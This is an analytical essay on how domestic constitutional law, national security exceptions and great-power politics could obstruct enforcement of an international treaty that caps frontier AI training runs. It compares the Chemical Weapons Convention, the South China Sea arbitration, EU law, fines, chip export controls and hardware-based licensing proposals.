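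The US Supreme Court has allowed routine inspections without a warrant in only a few closely regulated trades, such as firearms dealing and mining, and in 2015 it refused to add hotels. Data centres, which have far less history of regulation, would probably not qualify either. But inspectors need no warrant for what they can see from the air. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed the government to photograph a chemical plant from a plane. Large data centres are hard to hide from aerial cameras because of their cooling equipment and power lines, but photographs cannot show what the chips are computing.

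Arms control offers the closest precedent for on-site inspections under an AI agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine inspections of declared chemical plants and for challenge inspections, which one party can request anywhere in another's territory if it suspects a violation. The negotiators knew that the Fourth Amendment limits searches in the United States, and the treaty requires the inspected state to give the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" concerning property and searches. The state may not use those obligations to conceal a breach. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country to let them into the site, which gives officials time to seek a warrant.

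Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, American officials first ask the owner of a site for consent to inspect it. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials obtain an administrative warrant of the kind described in *Barlow's*. For a challenge inspection without consent, the Senate insisted on a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that inspectors will find evidence of a violation. The act also lets owners sue the American government if an inspection amounts to a taking of their property. This would matter to AI companies whose most valuable asset is a file that an inspector could copy.

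Another provision, which weakened the treaty more than any warrant requirement, lets the president refuse an inspection if he determines that it may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so a president who used this power could break the treaty while obeying American law. Any other government could pass the same law, and the United States could hardly object. Nobody had tested the provision by the convention's 25th anniversary in 2022, because no party had requested a challenge inspection.

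The United States handled nuclear inspections more openly. Its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which took effect in 2009, gives the agency wider access to nuclear sites and information, but excludes activities "with direct national security significance to the United States" and the places and information connected with them. Because the exclusion is part of the agreement, the United States can rely on it without breaching the agreement. But as a recognised nuclear power, the United States had no duty to accept these inspections. It volunteered partly to show states without nuclear weapons, which do not get the exclusion, that it would bear some of the same burden.

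AI treaty inspectors could probably do routine work under administrative warrants, such as visiting a declared data centre selected under a neutral plan, counting its chips and checking its computing records. A surprise search of an undeclared site would be harder, because a judge would want evidence, and a rival government might have to reveal its intelligence sources to provide it. The constitutional difficulty is therefore greatest for secret training runs, the case that worries treaty designers most.

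### Model weights and the First Amendment

Developers would also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program that the government classed as a munition. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that source code can be speech and that the government's licensing scheme for exporting it was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

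This protection less clearly extends to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody reads weights for that purpose. A developer could answer that publishing weights communicates research and that the model produces text. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

Even if model weights are speech, the government may regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for decrypting DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function and not any message. The Supreme Court applied a similar test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) and unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court gave considerable deference to the government's judgment about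 national security.

A limit on computing power should pass this test, since it applies whatever the model is trained to say. A ban on releasing model weights to the public is less likely to pass. A rule that stopped researchers from publishing papers about more efficient training methods would be the most vulnerable, although such papers could help a developer build a more dangerous model while staying under a computing limit. American courts almost never allow the government to block a publication in advance. In 1979, a federal judge did stop a magazine from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

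### China and the South China Sea award

China has had less need of constitutional arguments. No Chinese court can strike down a treaty, and the legislature's standing committee both ratifies important treaties and interprets the constitution. The Foreign Relations Law, in effect since July 2023, does give the government a domestic basis for refusing to comply, because it bars treaties that contravene the constitution and bars carrying out treaties in ways that harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. But when China faced an unwelcome ruling in 2016, it argued instead that the tribunal had no jurisdiction.

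The Philippines had brought the case in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China refused to take part. In a position paper of December 2014 it gave three reasons:

- The dispute was really about who owned the islands and reefs, which the convention does not regulate.
- If it did concern the convention, it was part of a dispute about maritime boundaries, which China had excluded from compulsory settlement in 2006.
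- The two countries had agreed to settle their disputes by negotiation.

The tribunal replied that it could decide what rights a reef generates without deciding who owns it. On 12 July 2016 it held that China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea had no legal basis where it exceeded the convention's limits. China declared the award null and void. China's position was weak, because Article 288 of the convention gives the tribunal the power to decide disputes about its own jurisdiction.

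China had also excluded military activities in 2006, and the tribunal's handling of that exclusion is more instructive for AI. The tribunal declined to rule on a stand-off between Chinese and Philippine vessels at Second Thomas Shoal because it considered the stand-off military. But it did rule on China's construction of artificial islands, since Chinese officials had repeatedly described the work as civilian. The tribunal decided for itself whether the exclusion applied, and it held China to its public statements. A body supervising AI could do the same if a government presented a data centre as commercial and then called it military when inspectors arrived. China's reaction suggests that a government might then reject the ruling, and others might refuse to join a treaty that allowed such rulings.

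### National security inside the EU

EU members can object under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, on which Poland based its claim about constitutional identity. The article also provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Court of Justice gives a narrow reading to the EU treaty rule that national security is each member state's sole responsibility. Britain, France and Belgium had required telecoms companies to keep or hand over customers' data for their security services, and argued that EU law did not apply. In *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court rejected that argument, holding that a state cannot escape EU law merely by showing that a measure protects national security. EU law can cover duties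 that a state imposes on private companies, even though it may not cover what the state's own agencies do directly. By analogy, the AI Act does not cover a defence ministry that trains its own model for weapons, but it probably covers a company that sells the same model to the army and the public.

The French government asked its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to declare that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. In April 2021 the Conseil refused to carry out this ultra vires review, but said it would set aside an EU rule that left a French constitutional requirement without effective protection. It counted safeguarding the nation's fundamental interests, including its security, as such a requirement. It then found that France could continue most of its data retention within the limits set by the Court of Justice. The decision avoided a direct conflict but kept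 a ground for refusal that France could easily invoke in a dispute over AI.

### What a treaty's drafters can settle

Most of the American objections concern procedure, so negotiators can address them in advance. They can allow time for inspectors to obtain a warrant, and limit chips and computing power instead of publications. Each party can pass its implementing statute before it ratifies, since José Medellín lost in the Supreme Court for lack of such a statute. The statute can also require an agency to adopt new limits. States' rights need not be an obstacle either, because the Framework Convention lets a federal state reserve the right to fit its obligations to its own division of powers, provided that the central government remains bound.

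Drafters can weaken an objection about jurisdiction but not remove it. They can list the questions that the treaty body may decide, forbid opt-outs on those questions and give the body final authority to rule on its own powers. A government that later denied the body's authority would have a weak legal case, but it could still ignore a ruling, as China ignored the South China Sea award despite its own weak case.

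Some conflicts will arise only after ratification. American courts may read the Bill of Rights more strictly in twenty years than they do now, and Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute. Precise treaty wording reduces the first risk but not the second.

National security is the hardest objection to draft around, although it is hardly a constitutional one. If each government decides what a national security exception covers, it can exempt any training run it wants to protect. If an international body decides, the United States is unlikely to join, because it has already refused to let World Trade Organization panels judge its security claims over metal tariffs. A middle course would copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a state giving inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way. For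 a data centre, that might mean sealed meters on the power supply or records of how many chips were running.

That compromise suits chemical weapons better than AI. An American chemical plant might have had secrets worth protecting from inspectors, but the United States had agreed to destroy its chemical weapons. Governments want to keep their frontier models. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC American laboratories had to maintain their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way will treat the training run itself as secret, and a security exception broad enough to satisfy it would exempt the activity the treaty was meant to limit.

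## Enforcing AI commitments against a state that refuses

Suppose a treaty on frontier AI is in force and its technical body can order a member state to halt a training run. A company in one member, the host state, starts a run that it expects to last nine months. After a month, inspectors find that the run will exceed the treaty's limit, and the body orders the host to stop it. The government passes the order on, but the company sues, and the host's highest court rules that the constitution does not let a foreign body shut down a private business. The government announces that it can do nothing more. The host is still in breach of the treaty, as Poland was, but the company continues the run, which has eight months left.

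The most detailed published proposal for giving a treaty body this power comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and a technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying capabilities.

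### What the older tools would need

The host's own courts could have stopped the run in the weeks before the highest court ruled if a statute had made the body's orders enforceable and kept a halt in place while a challenge was pending. Such a halt need not last long. The US Supreme Court, for example, decided the TikTok case about a month after agreeing to hear it. Once the highest court has ruled, lower judges could disregard its decision only under something like the EU's *Simmenthal* doctrine, which few states outside the EU would accept.

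To collect a fine from a host that refuses to pay, the treaty body would have to deduct it from money it owes the host. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would fund the body, so it would have nothing to deduct from, and either country could stop its contributions, as Russia did at the Council of Europe. Freezing funds until the host changes its law would also require the body to owe the host money.

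Taking away the host's vote would reduce its influence over the treaty, but the company could still finish training. Expelling the host would release it from the limit it is breaking. MIRI's draft tries to prevent states from escaping limits by leaving. It requires a state that wants to withdraw to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips before it leaves. But a government that says its constitution prevents it from halting one training run will hardly agree to surrender all its companies' chips.

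Other members could retaliate with tariffs or suspend agreements with the host. This would have any effect only if those members mattered to the host's economy and were willing to accept losses of their own. They could also suspend the same obligation and start training runs themselves, which would increase the danger the treaty was meant to reduce.

A settlement would take time. The European Central Bank kept buying bonds while it prepared the documents that satisfied Germany's constitutional court. An AI developer that keeps training during the talks may finish its model before they end.

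### How large and how fast a penalty would have to be

The Court of Justice fined Poland 105 days after the order the fine was meant to enforce. At that speed, the treaty body would fine the host on about day 135, halfway through a 270-day training run. At €1 million a day, the host would owe €135 million by the end of the run.

Developers spend far more than that. Gerut (2026), in *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*, reports that Meta planned capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026. The upper figure is about $400 million a day. A penalty of €1 million a day is roughly 0.3 per cent of that, and the whole €135 million is less than half a day's spending. The comparison is rough because Meta builds data centres for many purposes besides one training run, and the host state's taxpayers, not the company, would pay the fine. But even for Germany, the EU's biggest economy,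 the European Commission's formula gives at most about €1.4 million a day, while a penalty equal to a tenth of Meta's spending would be about $40 million a day.

The nine-month figure in the example comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that longer training runs make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend it will reach nine months around 2027, though Epoch AI's range is 2025 to 2029.

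More than four years passed between the Polish tribunal's constitutional claim and the judgment from Luxembourg that rejected it. In that time a developer could complete five nine-month training runs one after another. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of about three each year according to Epoch AI, and Scher and colleagues use the same rate. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the dispute began would take about 1.2 × 10²² four years later, just above the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. The estimate is uncertain, and Epoch AI's range is a factor of two to six a year, but even at a factor of two the same model would need only a sixteenth of the computing after four years.

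MIRI's draft therefore sets deadlines in hours and days. A state facing a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, which would leave American officials little time to obtain a warrant.

Even these deadlines are too long for a run just above the draft's limit. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 of them would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Inspectors could prove afterwards that the run happened, but they would rarely arrive in time to stop it. A treaty with a low limit therefore has to control who holds the chips before anyone breaks the limit.

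### After the model exists

Poland could close its Disciplinary Chamber and reinstate the judges it had suspended, but a state that lets a developer finish a forbidden model cannot undo the breach so easily. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The host could delete the weights in front of inspectors, but nobody could prove that no other copy existed.

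Fewer remedies remain as a model moves from training to release. During the training run, the developer can stop and lose little except time, because it saves intermediate versions of the model and can resume from one of them. After the run, while the developer keeps the weights private, inspectors could restrict how it uses the model, since running a large model for many users also takes many chips. Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would have to be more invasive than controls on training. Once the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, governments cannot stop people from using the model. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them openly. MIRI's draft would not recall these models, only limit further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

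A mistaken halt delays the developer and leaves its chips idle, while a mistaken refusal to halt may do permanent harm. This favours stopping first and arguing afterwards, as in the Białowieża forest case. But idle chips are expensive and a rival may overtake the developer during the delay, so courts will be more willing to accept immediate halts if the treaty compensates companies for wrongful ones.

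### Who controls the chips

Outsiders have more power over the equipment that a training run needs than over a government's budget. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of enforcement methods, describe how few companies supply it:

- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips require.
- SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, are the only producers of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use.
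- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

If these companies' governments stopped chip deliveries to the host, the AI company there could still finish its current training run on the chips it already has, but later runs would be at risk. A medium-sized country that imports all its AI chips would take this threat seriously, and its government might find a constitutional way to comply.

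The United States would have less to fear from such a threat. Taiwan and South Korea depend on it for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American components. American companies also design most of the world's AI chips, which makes the United States the best customer of the countries making the threat.

The United States and its allies have already used much of this power against China. They have restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment since 2022, so a treaty body could gain little by threatening to do so. It could offer to relax the controls if China complied and reimpose them if China stopped complying, but that offer loses value as Chinese manufacturers improve. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later decides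 to break them.

Existing chips are also hard to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government search would find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

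Many developers rent computing power. American companies run the largest international cloud services, so Washington could cut off a developer in a third country or a Chinese company that rents servers abroad. If the run in the example used rented servers, cutting off access would stop it within hours. No foreign government has comparable power over an American developer that trains in the United States. MIRI's team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could restrain other countries even if some never joined the treaty. That is plausible if both the United States and China belong to the coalition, but the coalition would be little help if either is the host.

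Members could also withhold shared benefits, such as access to approved models and data centres. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) works partly in this way, by offering states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power. Under MIRI's draft, only members could own large clusters of AI chips. Such benefits give smaller states a reason to comply, but the United States and China would have little to lose because they would supply most of the benefits themselves.

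### Fines on companies

The host's highest court ruled that the government may not stop the run, but it did not order the company to continue. If foreign regulators make the run expensive enough, the company can decide to end it without violating any constitution.

The EU has the clearest powers to do this, because the European Commission's AI Office can order providers of general-purpose models to take corrective steps and can fine them (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €200 billion could therefore be fined €6 billion, which a state paying €1 million a day would take more than sixteen years to reach. The Commission can also enforce the fine against the company's assets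 in Europe through national courts, which it cannot do against a state.

The Commission has so far used only its power to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, five days later than Mätzler does. Some went to leading developers and concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. No fine under Article 101 had become public by early December.

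In the example, the Commission could not fine the company simply for ignoring the treaty. It would need to show that the company had breached the AI Act, for example by failing to assess serious risks, or the EU would have to write the treaty's limits into the Act. The Commission would also have no power over a developer that trains only for the Chinese market or for its own government.

American developers want European customers, so fines and the loss of the market would hurt them, but the US government would probably retaliate. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law in 2026, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The article also describes researchers and civil-society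 groups urging the Commission to use its new powers early. Their concern is reasonable, because companies will take the maximum fine less seriously if the Commission seems afraid to impose it. But a fine large enough to stop a frontier training run would be many times the one on Google, and Trump would be defending a company that had just won in its own country's highest court.

### What the draft treaties provide

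An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, as have most later ones. These proposals are more specific about detecting a breach than about dealing with a state that admits one and continues. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven a registry of chip locations, but only four include a way to switch chips off and three include export controls on AI chips. Their comparison covers technical measures but not legal or political obstacles, including the kind of court ruling the host relies on.

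**Proposals modelled on the nuclear system.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency, based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a Secure Chips Agreement, based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The agency would help set safeguards and check that states apply them. If the system worked like its nuclear model, the agency would report the host state to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions, though the United States and China could each veto them.

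The nuclear non-proliferation system could not stop even a poor, isolated state that was determined to build a weapon. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its programme despite UN sanctions. The treaty probably still did much to keep the number of nuclear powers low. But Scher and colleagues consider even one successful violation of an AI agreement too many, because a superintelligence built anywhere could threaten everyone.

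Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would initially form the executive council, which would decide by consensus. If the host were any other state, enforcement would be quick. The council could find a violation and then demand closer monitoring, require the host to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members must first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. A state that takes protective action must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop.

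If the host were the United States, the same council could do almost nothing. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to pause a run, and the draft, unlike Article 7 of the EU treaty, does not exclude the accused state from the vote on its own violation. Chinese inspectors could refuse their written approval for an American training run, but that would not stop the run. China could then only act alone. Its last remedy would be an attack on the United States under Article XII, which lets any member take protective action on credible evidence without waiting for the council.

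Such an attack would be difficult to justify legally. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and countermeasures must never involve force. According to the draft, the speed and scale of the threat could make pre-emptive self-defence necessary, but few governments would accept that a training run in another country amounts to an armed attack. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so a strike could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

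Some proposals rely on the chips themselves for enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that chips could deactivate themselves after exceeding a limit, or stop when a regulator revokes their licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices, called flexHEGs, that manufacturers could add to AI chips. These would check whether a computation follows agreed rules without revealing the developer's secrets, and could also block computations that break the rules. In the example, the run would stop at the limit even though the host's highest court had ruled for the company.

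### Designing for a refusal

The treaty's members could make the host's refusal less likely by having the constitutional dispute earlier. Each state would pass its implementing law first, and the treaty would enter into force only after enough states had done so. In France, the government or 60 members of either house of parliament can ask the Constitutional Council whether a treaty conflicts with the constitution before France ratifies it. The US Supreme Court does not give advisory opinions, but Congress could let its statute take effect a year before the treaty, which would give developers time to challenge it. If they won, the United States could renegotiate or stay out without having broken a promise. Even if the statute survived, a later Congress or court could still undo it.

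The law could also promise to compensate developers if a halt proves unjustified, since a compensation fund helped satisfy Italy's Constitutional Court in the dispute over Nazi crimes. The Fifth Amendment lets the US government take private property for public use if it pays the owner, and Scher and colleagues suggest this as a legal basis for moving American chips into monitored sites. A company that is paid for its idle chips has a weaker constitutional complaint, though the government may be reluctant to accept the cost.

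Automatic triggers, like the one in the Iran snapback, remove the need for a vote after a breach. An AI treaty could list the penalties for each type of violation in advance and have all members impose them together, so the host could not single out one member for retaliation. Members would still have to carry out the penalties, and some might not. Russia, for example, did not accept the restored sanctions on Iran.

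A chip licence that expires is harder to evade than a sanction. Every few weeks the chip would need a new code from the treaty body, or from several governments, and without one it would stop working. Nobody would have to enter the host's territory or win a case in its courts. Scher and colleagues mention such licences, along with switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but they leave both out of their draft.

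Governments have good reasons to hesitate. Whoever issues the codes could also withhold them in a trade dispute or a war, and the same chips may be running hospitals, banks or military systems. A hacker who stole the codes could cause similar damage. Millions of chips already in use also lack this secure hardware, and owners who do not want new restrictions can refuse to update their software. The host's court might even order the company's chips freed from the licensing system, which would give engineers a legal reason to look for a way around it.

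If each state paid a deposit into an account abroad when it joined the treaty, the treaty body could deduct penalties from it. A deposit that covered a year of penalties at a tenth of Meta's planned spending would come to $14.5 billion. The United States or China could afford to lose even that if its government believed that the model would give it a decisive advantage. The prospect of recovering its frozen reserves has not led Russia to withdraw from Ukraine. Scher and colleagues suggest another form of deposit, in which states build important AI infrastructure in third countries that would confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. The owner would then lose computing power as well as money, but a great power would have to place its most valuable machines outside its own protection.

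Members also need ways to detect a breach that don't depend on the host's judges. They can use satellites, records of chip sales and reports from whistleblowers, who could get asylum under MIRI's draft. Devices on the chips could also report forbidden runs directly. An American court might treat compulsory reporting as a search, but a company that bought its chips on that condition would have less reason to object. Through detection, the other members would learn that they need to respond, but detection alone would not stop the run.

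*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that developers build AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. If such agents did much of the engineering work at the host's company, they would refuse to help with the forbidden run. The paper acknowledges unsolved technical, legal and political problems, including how an agent should interpret a treaty. In the example, the agent would have to choose between the treaty body's order and the judgment of the host's highest court. The company could also switch to agents without the restriction.

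### Can a treaty bind a great power?

Sceptics can argue that every one of these tools ultimately depends on a decision by the state it is meant to restrain. The United States vetoed a resolution about Nicaragua and appealed its WTO cases to a body without judges, and China ignored the South China Sea award. Neither would give a foreign institution control over its most valuable technology, and if one did, it could take that control back. Even MIRI's draft gives both countries a veto, which supports the sceptics' case.

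*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) replies that heavy enforcement may be unnecessary. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers holding back to racing if the other holds back too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, while racing alone is worth 2 because it risks losing control of the AI or provoking a war. A state that trusts the other then has no reason to cheat, and the treaty needs no penalty. But if a government thinks racing alone is worth 4, because the winner would dominate everyone else, it gains by cheating unless it expects to lose more than 1 as a result.

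Which side is right therefore depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. Leaders in Washington and Beijing will restrain themselves and each other if they think it would probably escape their control, but mutual interest will not be enough if they see it mainly as a weapon that the other side must not get first. American officials who describe their laboratories' lead as a defence against China seem closer to the second view.

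Reciprocity can help in either case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines an agreement in which chips verify compliance but do not enforce it. Each state would know that if it stopped complying or blocked verification, the others would probably do the same, and everyone would be in greater danger. Such an agreement needs no court that could overrule a national one, but it does need reliable verification, because a state that complies alone may put itself at a disadvantage while hardly reducing the risk (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped on its own, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

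Nuclear arms control shows that great powers can keep agreements through reciprocity, even when no court can force them to comply. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty, and inspectors from both sides carried out hundreds of visits under the START I treaty in the 1990s. But reciprocity did not repair the 1987 treaty when it broke down. The United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew in 2019, leaving both free to build the missiles again. The United States could spend years complaining before it withdrew because a few illegal missiles did not decide the balance between the two countries, but a government that fears a rival's decisive breakthrough in AI might wait only weeks.

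Fear of that outcome would give the host's government a reason to find another way to stop the run. Its highest court ruled out one method, closing a private business on a foreign body's orders. The treaty requires the run to stop, but normally leaves the means to the state. The government could ask its parliament for a domestic law with the same limit, buy the company's computing time for some other purpose, or pay the company to stop. At $400 million a day, paying would be expensive, but a rich state could afford it for the weeks it takes to pass a law. If the government tries none of these, the other members can reasonably conclude that it wants the model and is using the court's ruling as an excuse.
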